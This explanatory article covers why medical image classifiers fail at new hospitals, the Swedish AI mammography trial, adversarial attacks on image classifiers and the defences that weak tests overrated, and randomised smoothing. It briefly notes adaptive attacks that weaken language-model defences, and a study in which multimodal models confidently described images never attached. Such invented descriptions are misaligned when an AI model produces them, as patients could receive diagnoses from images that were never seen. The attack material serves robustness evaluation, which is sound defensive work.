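Zech's team also trained a network to identify the hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

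To test whether the networks used this information, the team built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on held-out images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
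| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The balanced set gave the worst held-out score and the best score in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the images from there showed pneumonia, but the gap between the held-out and Indiana scores was statistically significant for all four unbalanced sets.

The original network's 0.815 in Indiana was no worse than its score within Mount Sinai or NIH. Its ability to read lungs may therefore have transferred fairly well, while the advantage it got from identifying the hospital disappeared. Developers could detect this kind of inflated score without outside images by testing the network on each hospital's images separately.

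### Shortcut learning and the held-out test

Shortcut learning means relying on a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. Suppose a portable scanner leaves a small mark on its images. Hospital A uses it mainly for patients too ill to walk to the X-ray department, while hospital B uses it for half of all patients, ill or healthy.

| Hospital | Ill, with mark | Ill, no mark | Healthy, with mark | Healthy, no mark | Correct if "mark" means "ill" |
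|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 180 of 200 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 of 200 |

A classifier that looks only at the mark is right 90% of the time at hospital A and 50% at hospital B, which is no better than chance. Another classifier that looks at the lungs might be right 80% of the time at both. If developers at A hold out a random quarter of their images for testing, the mark will correlate with illness in that quarter too, and they will choose the classifier that reads the mark. A larger held-out test would only measure the 90% more precisely. That figure is correct for A, but the classifier's advantage there is fragile because it depends on how A uses its scanner.

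The remedy is external validation, testing on images from a hospital that supplied none of the training data. This exposes a classifier's reliance on the mark if the new hospital uses its scanner differently, but some shortcuts work everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a drain into the chest, and many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show patients who already have a drain. Zech and colleagues warned that a classifier might learn to look for the drain and then miss untreated patients in the emergency department. Since hospitals everywhere use drains, the classifier could still score well in an external test, so testers would have to score patients without drains separately. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports that researchers have found this shortcut in two large public collections of X-rays, and similar results in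 newer models that learn from images paired with text.

### How researchers traced the COVID-19 shortcuts

In 2020 several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee followed the usual method in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). The 408 COVID-19 images came from scientific publications and websites, and the images without COVID-19 came from NIH. A network could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources to tell which images showed COVID-19. On X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the first collection, even though all the Spanish images came from one region.

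To find the features behind the predictions, the team made saliency maps, which show how strongly each part of an image affects the result. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the picture. The team also trained other networks to make a healthy patient's X-ray look like a COVID-19 patient's, and the reverse. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also added and removed markers.

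Finally, the team edited images by hand to test whether the suspected features mattered. When they swapped the markers between a COVID-19 image and a healthy one, the classifier's odds of COVID-19 for the healthy patient rose by a factor of about a million. Only four of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had a larger effect. Moving a healthy patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image raised the odds by a factor of about 700. Each result comes from one or two images, so the effect sizes may not be typical.

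Some of the performance that remained at the new hospitals may also have come from shortcuts. For instance, DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex at hospitals they had not trained on, and sex may be related to the chance of having COVID-19. The team concluded that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the performance. The harm was probably small, since clinical use of these models was likely "rare or nonexistent", as DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021).

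### Identical training, different classifiers

Training usually starts from partly random numbers, so repeating it produces a slightly different classifier. DeGrave's team therefore audited hundreds of models instead of one (Physics World, *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*).

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied how much these differences matter. They call a training method underspecified if it can produce many classifiers that do equally well on the held-out test but behave differently elsewhere. As an analogy, suppose the held-out test can check only whether x + y = 10. The pairs (5, 5) and (9, 1) both pass, but give different results at a new hospital where only x matters.

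In one experiment, the team trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting values for the last stage of training. The team tested them on 3,712 images from the usual cameras and 287 from a type of camera not in the training data. The networks' AUCs varied more on the new camera. Results on smaller test sets vary more by chance, but a statistical test that allowed for this gave a z-value of 2.47, and chance alone would produce a value at least that high about 0.7% of the time. Two of the networks were also nearly identical in how well their predicted probabilities matched the true rates of disease on the four familiar types of camera, but clearly different on the fifth.

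That experiment was small, with ten networks and one new camera, but a larger one with everyday photographs gave a similar result. Fifty networks averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. When the team made the pictures very blocky, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Scores on the ordinary test were little help in predicting which networks would do best on the blocky pictures.

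Underspecification differs from the problem of the mark at hospital A, which every classifier trained there would tend to use because it improves the score. When a method is underspecified, different solutions do equally well on the held-out test, so chance determines which one training produces, much as test cylinders that were meant to be identical buckled at different loads. The result of a stress test therefore applies only to the trained classifier that was tested, and developers who retrain it need to repeat the test.

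### Rankings that transfer and cut-offs that do not

More recent classifiers often rank patients well at a new hospital but flag too many or too few of them. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on NIH X-rays and tested them on images from Stanford and Hanoi. At Stanford, one network's average AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824. In Hanoi it rose from 0.829 to 0.893, probably because radiologists had labelled those images more carefully.

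In use, a classifier also needs a cut-off score above which it flags a patient. With the cut-offs chosen at NIH, the same network detected 42% of oedema cases (fluid in the lungs) there but only about one in 121 at Stanford, even though it still ranked oedema patients well. For example, if ill patients at a new hospital score around 0.3 and healthy ones around 0.1, the ranking is perfect, but a cut-off of 0.5 flags nobody.

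*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that models moved between public collections usually kept finding the disease but raised more false alarms. A hospital can adjust a model's cut-off, but because models can err in either direction, it needs some reliably labelled images of its own to know whether to raise or lower it.

Conditions also change within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of patients from the same institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first set, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on the second, which continued until January 2022.

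DeGrave and colleagues called for the use of explanation methods, such as saliency maps, before any clinical use. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether the maps could warn a doctor about individual mistakes, and found that they added almost no information beyond the classifier's own confidence. The recommendation and the finding are compatible, because DeGrave's team used maps from many images to form suspicions and then checked them by editing images, whereas a doctor would see one map and have no such check.

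### Correct answers without the image

Large multimodal models, which accept text and images, can answer questions about medical images. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from multiple-choice questions published by two medical journals, the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) and JAMA, and OpenAI's GPT-5 kept most of its score.

| Questions | GPT-5 with the image | GPT-5 without it |
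|---|---|---|
| JAMA | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| NEJM | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| 175 NEJM questions that need the image | 66.3% | 37.7% |

A good doctor could also answer some of these questions from the written case. But clinicians had chosen the last group of questions because the text alone should not be enough to answer them, and random guessing would score 20%. GPT-5's score without the image fell to that level when the researchers replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, so it had apparently been using familiar combinations of questions and options.

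*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) took this further by training a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. Without access to the X-rays, the model beat the leading multimodal models on the held-out questions, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The held-out questions presumably shared patterns of wording with the training questions, much as held-out X-rays carry the same marks as training X-rays from the same hospital.

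Despite these results, a model may still use an image when it has one. *JMed48k* (2026) compared 20 models on Japanese medical licensing questions with and without the pictures. GPT-5 mini scored 23.1 percentage points higher with the pictures, while the correct answers from models built for medicine were largely on questions they could also answer without them. Researchers can distinguish these two kinds of model by removing the images, but not from a high score alone. The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones need their own tests.

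Asadi's team also asked leading models about images without attaching any. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. A more immediate danger is that a patient whose photograph fails to upload could receive a diagnosis anyway.

### Whether more data helps

Larger and more varied training data has improved results on unfamiliar images, but it has not eliminated shortcuts or underspecification. Direct measurements of shortcuts in medicine are scarce, so it is hard to say how much this data has reduced them.

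D'Amour's team tested a larger network that had first trained on about 300 million images. It classified 55.5% of the blocky pictures correctly, compared with 19.7% for the smaller network. Because the network was also larger, the improvement did not come from data alone. Repeated training runs still differed far more on some altered pictures than on the ordinary test.

Zech's results show why training on more hospitals can both help and harm. The network trained on two hospitals scored 0.815 in Indiana, while those trained on one scored 0.725 and 0.756, though with only 39 cases the difference may be chance. But combining the hospitals also created the shortcut, because pneumonia was much more common at one of them. Adding hospitals helps most when the source of an image does not predict the disease.

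Large collections may also be less varied than they look. In *Dataset Collections*, Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026) examined 565,000 three-dimensional scans from 1,034 public datasets and found at least 118,000 duplicate pairs. If one copy is in the training data and the other is in the test data, the test becomes too easy.

How carefully a dataset is collected seems to matter more than its size. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a search for differences in sharpness and contrast between X-rays with and without COVID-19. The researchers found them in an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three curated by medical professionals. They looked only for certain kinds of shortcut, so those three collections may contain others.

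### The Swedish mammography trial

The evidence for AI in breast screening is much stronger, because researchers measured its effect in practice. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI.

The women were aged 40 to 74, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and helped radiologists spot suspicious areas. One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each mammogram scored 10. In the other group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI.

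| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, including cancers that screening missed. The trial's main aim was to show that AI would not increase their rate by more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial met its aim but did not show a reduction.

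Most of the gain in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening. If the interval rate had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76), or 78%. Screening can find cancers that would never have caused harm, so finding more is not always a benefit. But most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* describes this as a sign of real benefit. The same position paper reports a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading work.

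The trial showed that Swedish radiologists using this software in this way found more cancers than two radiologists without AI and raised no more false alarms. Unlike a held-out test, the trial used random assignment to make the two groups of women comparable, and it counted cancers that appeared later against the group that had missed them. It did not test the software on its own, and the result may not carry over to different mammography machines, other populations or countries where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. Studies without random assignment have found 17% and 18% more cancers with AI, which is encouraging but weaker evidence.

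Software updates also need monitoring. The trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study, reports that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. The two versions performed about equally on interval cancers. The newer version looks better, but under the Swedish arrangement it would also change which women's mammograms a second radiologist reads.

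A new mammography machine could also shift the scores, as the move to Stanford did for oedema. A clinic could notice this within weeks by tracking how many women score 10 and how many it calls back for further tests. A rise in interval cancers could take two years to show.

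## Image classifiers whose defences passed weak tests

The X-ray classifiers lost accuracy on ordinary images from other hospitals. A classifier can fail far more completely if somebody chooses the images to fool it. An attacker can search for a small change to a photograph of a horse, often one that people can't see, that makes an accurate classifier label it a ship. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. Researchers have studied adversarial examples since 2013 and have trained hundreds of classifiers to resist them, but many defences looked strong only because their developers tested them with a weak search.

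### How to measure robust accuracy

Testers first limit how much an attacker may change each image. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, a common limit lets the attacker raise or lower each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The tester then searches for the most harmful permitted change to each test image. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier still gets right after these changes, and clean accuracy is the share it gets right when the images are unaltered.

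A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, each with up to 17 permitted settings, so there are about 10^3,780 permitted versions of one photograph. Testers can't try them all, so they calculate the gradient, which measures how a tiny change in each colour value affects the classifier's error. A standard search moves every value a small step in the direction that increases the error, pulls back any value that has passed the limit, and repeats this many times.

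Any change the search finds that fools the classifier is a real weakness, but the search can miss others, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues call the difference between the two figures "obscurity". Suppose a permitted change could fool the classifier on 700 of 1,000 images, but the search finds such a change for only 250 of them. The measured robust accuracy is 75%, the true figure is 30%, and the obscurity is 45 percentage points.

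### Nine published defences, tested again

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences from papers accepted that year by a leading machine-learning conference, keeping to the limits each paper had set. The papers had argued that their methods would withstand an attacker who knew everything about the classifier except its random choices.

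| Defence | Images | Permitted change | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns each colour value into a coarse code) | CIFAR-10 | 8 per colour value | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (flags images unusually far from their neighbours) | CIFAR-10 | 8 per colour value | 5% |
| Input transformations (crop, compress or rebuild the image) | ImageNet, everyday photographs | Limit on the average change | 0% |
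| Stochastic activation pruning (switches off random parts of the network) | CIFAR-10 | 8 per colour value | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 8 per colour value | 0% |
| PixelDefend (moves the image towards more typical ones) | CIFAR-10 | 8 per colour value | 9% |
| Defense-GAN (replaces the image with a similar generated one) | MNIST, handwritten digits | Limit on the average change | 55% |
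| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 8 per colour value | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 4 per colour value | 15% |

All but the last two owed their results to gradients that misled the search. Athalye and his colleagues overcame six of those seven completely and Defense-GAN partly. (Three of the papers also proposed adding adversarial training to their method. The table shows the method alone.)

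The published accuracies had been much higher. The best input transformations kept over 60% accuracy, and PixelDefend kept 46%. The developers of random resizing considered a test covering many more of the possible resizings but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". The classifier's accuracy was 32.8% in their own strongest test and 0% in the re-test, which searched over the random choices.

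The most impressive claim was 80% accuracy under attack, for thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training. In the re-test, accuracy fell to 30%, lower than with adversarial training alone, so adding thermometer encoding had made the classifier weaker. The original paper's results already suggested that its direct attack on the defended classifier was too weak. That attack left accuracy at 80%, while images altered to fool a different classifier reduced it to 67%. A direct attack should have done more damage.

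Uesato and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a search that doesn't use the classifier's gradient. It tries small random changes to the image, compares the resulting scores and moves in the direction that seems worst for the classifier. Accuracy under attack fell from 75% to 0% for one ImageNet defence but stayed at about 47% for adversarial training.

### How a gradient can hide a weakness

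The effect is easiest to see when an attacker can change only one number, x, from 0 up to a limit of 8. Suppose the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer is

lead = 3.5 − x.

The classifier is right when the lead is positive. The line slopes downward at x = 0, so the search increases x, passes 3.5 and finds an error.

Suppose a defence rounds x down to a whole number before the classifier uses it. The lead then falls in steps. It is 3.5 until x reaches 1, then 2.5 until x reaches 2, and so on. The classifier is wrong for every x from 4 upward, so rounding has moved the point of failure from 3.5 to 4. But the slope on each step is zero, so a search that follows the slope never leaves the starting point. The tester finds no error up to the limit of 8, which makes the classifier look twice as robust as it is.

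A tester who knows about the rounding can follow the slope of the original, unrounded function and then check the result on the rounded one. The re-test handled thermometer encoding in roughly this way. With ten levels, thermometer encoding turns colour values of 0.61 and 0.66 (on a scale from 0 to 1) into the same code, six ones followed by four zeros, so a small change in colour usually leaves the code unchanged.

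Randomness interferes with the search in a different way, because the gradient changes each time the classifier runs. Stochastic activation pruning was originally tested with only a single step along one such gradient, and averaging ten gradients at every step was enough to defeat it. PixelDefend involves such a long chain of calculations that its gradient becomes unusable, so the re-test replaced that chain with a simple approximation when calculating the search direction.

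### Why adversarial training held up

In adversarial training, developers run the search during training and teach the classifier the right answers for the altered images. They choose the network's internal numbers, w, to minimise the average over the training images of

max error(w, x + δ, y), for changes δ within the limit,

where x is an image and y its correct label. In practice they can't find the exact maximum, so they use the worst change that the search turns up.

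Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the 47% accuracy that the developers of adversarial training had claimed. Even so, an attacker can fool the classifier on more than half of the images. The 47% figure also applies only to changes of up to 8 per colour value, and training against those changes gives limited protection against other kinds.

The quality of the search used in training also matters. The thermometer-encoded classifier did so badly against a better search because its own encoding had weakened the one it trained against.

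### Warning signs and adaptive tests

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that a gradient may be misleading a search. One is that permitting a larger change does not raise the classifier's failure rate. Any change allowed under a limit of 4 is also allowed under a limit of 8, so a search that works should fool the classifier at least as often under the higher limit. A second sign is that the search sometimes fails even with no limit, when the attacker could replace the cat with a picture of a ship.

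The other signs are cases where a weaker search does better than a stronger one: a single-step attack does more damage than a many-step attack, an attacker without access to the classifier beats one with full access, or random guessing finds errors that the gradient search missed.

These signs can appear even when nobody has designed a defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot*, a 2025 study of classifiers that read voting papers, found gradients of exactly zero in two types of network. The classifiers were so confident that limited numerical precision rounded the gradients to zero. In a third type, the failure rate did not rise steadily as the permitted change to the image grew. A modified measure of error solved the problem.

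Researchers began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound, although the original paper had warned that the list might be incomplete. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found a counterexample, a defence that added random noise inside the network and showed none of the signs. On images from 100 ImageNet categories, with attacks limited to changing each colour value by at most 4, a network with adversarial training alone kept 50.9% accuracy. The noise appeared to raise this to 60.6%. When the team averaged the gradient over 25 random draws, the noisy network kept only 44.5%, so the noise had made it easier to fool.

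A checklist can't replace an adaptive test, one designed with knowledge of the particular defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises developers to ask which attack could defeat their method and then try hard to make it work. Existing attacks with their usual settings are not enough, because researchers developed them against earlier defences.

*AutoAdvExBench* (2025) still lists misleading gradients as the most common reason for incorrect claims of robustness. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a defence that compresses images before classifying them did well against searches that used its own gradient, but its accuracy collapsed when the researchers used a substitute gradient or none. Other compression methods, which produced more realistic images, lost only a little accuracy in the same tests. Compression can therefore provide real robustness,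 but only the adaptive tests showed which methods did.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the twelve language-model defences it tested were far weaker under adaptive tests than their developers had reported.

### Standard tests and the results in 2026

In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, which combines four different searches and has no settings for the tester to choose. An image counts as correct only if the classifier withstands all four, because one search can miss failures that another finds. If one search fools the classifier on images 1 to 3 out of ten and another on images 4 to 6, each alone gives a robust accuracy of 70%, but together they show that it is at most 40%.

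Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 defended classifiers. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that in all but one case they measured a lower robust accuracy than the developers had, often by more than 10 percentage points.

AutoAttack is now the standard test for RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers. Because the test is fixed, developers may come to design defences that happen to defeat it. RobustBench therefore restricts the kinds of defence it accepts and invites adaptive tests from outsiders. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that unverified code and unequal computing budgets can also distort results, and they built a benchmark that ranks the searches used in such tests.

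Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen well above 47%. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74% by training on 300 million artificial images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 models from the ranking, the most robust of which has 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy. That model uses *MeanSparse* (2024), a method that removes small variations inside a trained network. Its developers ran an adaptive test on a smaller network, which lowered the score somewhat but left a clear improvement, though a developer's own attempt to break a defence is weaker evidence than an outsider's. Progress then seems to have slowed, as *Lipschitz Thinking*, a review from October 2026, still gives 74% as the best result.

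Robustness also costs clean accuracy. These are Bunzel's averages:

| Images | Limit per colour value | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best undefended classifier | Loss compared with a similar undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 98 models | 8 | 53.4% | 87.5% | 99.5% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 38 models | 8 | 32.1% | 66.6% | 96.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 30 models | 4 | 46.7% | 73.1% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

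The last column is the fairer comparison, because the best undefended classifiers often also have better designs. It is still approximate, because about half of the defended models had no published undefended version, and Bunzel used a related network for those.

The most robust CIFAR-10 model would make about 640 errors on 10,000 unaltered images, while the best undefended model would make 50. If an attacker could fool the undefended model every time, the robust model would make fewer errors overall only when more than about 7% of the images were adversarial. An error that an attacker chooses may do much more harm than an accidental one, which would lower that threshold.

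Larger networks and more data probably won't close the remaining gap. Bartoldson and colleagues predict from the trend across their own models that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. They estimate that reaching that level with current methods would take about 10^30 calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 chips of the time. In a small study, people also scored about 90% on the altered images. About one image in ten had changed so much that its original label no longer fitted, so part of the measured failure is due to the test.

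### Failures that an average conceals

Robust accuracy measures how many images fail within the limit, but not how large a change it takes to make them fail. Two classifiers can both score 75% even if the remaining 25% of images fail after a change of 1 per colour value in one classifier and only after a change of 7 in the other.

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, argue that testers should deliberately look for the easiest failures. They picked 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, choosing ones where a small change seemed likely to alter the classifier's answer, and gave each a plausible wrong label. Where the classifier had learned the wrong label after adversarial training, they searched for a permitted change to the image that would restore the right one. They succeeded for 91.1% of these images, while an ordinary attack fooled the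 same classifier on 36.8% of the test images it normally got right. For 61% of the relabelled images, half the permitted change was enough.

The two percentages are not directly comparable. The classifier had learned a false label that conflicted with what it had learned from similar images, so it is unsurprising that a small perturbation restored the true one. The differences between training methods are more informative. Three methods had robust accuracies between 49.8% and 52.7%, but their success rates on relabelled images ranged from 64.3% to 91.1%. This comparison is also imperfect, because the methods had learned different shares of the false labels. The experiment supports the argument that methods with similar average robustness can have different weaknesses, but it doesn't show how many natural images are as fragile as the relabelled ones.

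### Whether worst-case tests exaggerate the risk

Some researchers think this line of testing overstates the danger. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews attacks reported as real-world and finds that many were academic demonstrations with no malicious attacker and often no obvious motive for one. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and concluded that research often assumes attackers have more information than they would in practice. They also found that all six types of attack they considered were relevant to some real systems.

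A related proposal is to measure how likely a random permitted change is to cause an error. *PRBench* (2025) calls this more practical, because many users only need the risk to stay below an acceptable level. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes training against the worst case as too conservative and aims for robustness to most changes. A classifier fooled by one permitted change in a million would score almost perfectly on such a measure but fail a worst-case test.

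Carlini and colleagues reply that random tests would almost certainly miss a one-in-a-billion failure, whether in a classifier or in aircraft software, but a deliberate search may find it quickly. They accept that limiting attacks to small pixel changes matches real threats poorly. But they think a classifier that fails under those limits will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. This is plausible, but they don't prove it.

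The right measure depends on whether the system faces only noise or also an attacker. Camera noise is very unlikely to hit a one-in-a-million weakness, so an average is reasonable for a system that faces only noise. An attacker, however, can search for that weakness and use it repeatedly. The objection also doesn't apply to the defences that failed in 2018, because their developers had claimed protection against this kind of attacker.

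*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that published attacks worked much less often on commercial traffic-sign readers than academic tests had suggested, probably in part because the commercial systems store signs they have already detected. Yet some attacks succeeded every time against particular functions of particular systems, so drivers of cars with those systems could still be at risk even if the average success rate across all products is low.

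## Randomised smoothing, which proves a margin for an image classifier

Even a strong search for harmful changes can miss some. For some classifiers, researchers can instead prove that no change below a certain size, called the certified radius, will alter the answer for a given image. The certified radius is a lower bound on the classifier's capacity, and the demand is the largest change an attacker can make.

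### Why a confident score is not a margin

A classifier gives each class a score and answers with the highest. A large lead over the second class looks like a safety margin, but as Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues point out in *RRISE* (2026), a confidence score guarantees nothing about nearby inputs. The distance to a wrong answer also depends on how fast the lead can shrink as the image changes. If the lead never changes by more than K per unit of change in the image, then

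certified radius = lead / K.

Suppose one classifier labels an image "horse" with a lead of 8 and has a K of 40, so its certified radius is 0.2. A second classifier is less confident, with a lead of only 1, but its K is 0.5, so its certified radius is 2 and it provably tolerates ten times as much change.

To measure the size of a change, researchers usually put colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, square the change in each value, add the squares and take the square root. A change of size 1 could alter each of 1,000 colour values by about 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

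The maximum rate K is called the Lipschitz constant, and a useful value is hard to find for a neural network. Multiplying the maximum rates of all the layers gives a valid K, but it is usually far too large. If each of 20 layers can at most double a difference, the product is about a million, but the true maximum might be 50 because no single change is doubled by every layer. With a lead of 8, the provable radius would then be 0.000008 instead of 0.16.

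*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this problem by building networks from layers that cannot enlarge differences between inputs. One pass through such a network gives a certificate with no element of chance. The largest network, with 2 billion parameters, classified 22.4% of ImageNet photographs correctly with a certified radius of at least 1. The restriction reduces accuracy, and the same network classified only 41% of unaltered photographs correctly.

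### Certifying one image by adding noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify a majority vote instead of the network itself. Their method works with any network, and the tester needs no knowledge of its insides. Two earlier groups had proved weaker guarantees for the same idea. To certify one image, the tester follows these steps:

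1. Make 100 copies of the image and add random noise to every colour value. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Run the copies through the network and note the most common answer.
2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that answer. (Reusing the first 100 would bias the count, because they determined which answer to count.)
3. From the count, calculate p, a lower bound on the share of all possible noisy copies that would get that answer. The bound holds with 99.9% confidence.
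4. If p is one half or less, decline to certify. Otherwise the certified radius is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

A fraction p of a bell curve lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its average. With σ = 0.5, an image with p = 0.9 has Φ⁻¹(p) = 1.28 and a radius of 0.64. An image with p = 0.99 has Φ⁻¹(p) = 2.33 and a radius of 1.16. If an attacker can change an image by at most 0.4, the image with p = 0.9 has a margin of at least 0.24.

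The last step assumes that all the other votes go to a single rival. If the tester also has an upper bound q on the share of every other class, the radius is (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). For p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, the radius rises from 0.13 to 0.38. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) gives a less wasteful way to calculate such bounds for many classes at once.

The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. With σ = 0.5, it typically moves a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels by about 194 units, while the certified radius is around 1. The network therefore has to learn from noisy images. Without that training, certified accuracy drops sharply, as Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) show in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*.

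### The idea of the proof

The noisy copies form a cloud around the original image. If an attacker shifts the image slightly, the cloud shifts with it, but the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Suppose the network answers "horse" for at least 90% of the old cloud. In the worst case, the other 10% lies where the new cloud gains most, beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the shift.

With σ = 0.5, a flat boundary that cuts off 10% of the cloud lies 0.64 from its centre. If the attacker moves the image 0.4 towards the boundary, "horse" still gets at least 68% of the votes. At 0.64 the centre reaches the boundary and the vote could be tied. No real network can do worse than this, so the answer is safe for any shift smaller than 0.64. Cohen and his colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from p alone.

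Smoothing gives the classifier a known limit on its rate of change, which an ordinary network lacks. If p is the exact share of votes, Φ⁻¹(p) can change by at most 1/σ per unit of change in the image. Like the reliability index, Φ⁻¹(p) measures the distance to failure in standard deviations. Structural engineers have to guess the distributions of loads and strengths, whereas here the tester generates the noise and so chooses its distribution.

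### How the number of copies limits the radius

Even if all the copies get the same answer, the tester cannot conclude that p is 1. With n copies in full agreement and a permitted error chance of 0.001, the lower bound is 0.001^(1/n). These are the largest radii that can result when σ is 0.5:

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower bound p | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
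| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

A radius of 2 would take about 220,000 copies. More noise raises the limit in proportion, but it also hides more of the picture.

A careless calculation of p can produce a false certificate. When all 100 copies agree, the usual textbook approximation gives zero uncertainty, so p would be 1 and the radius infinite. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) recommends exact confidence intervals because approximate ones can overestimate p in small samples or when p is close to 1.

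### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large. In 2019, smoothing was the only method that could certify a useful share of full-size ImageNet photographs, which come in 1,000 classes.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Images tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 500 |
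| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 64% | 51% | 33% | 500 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 100 |

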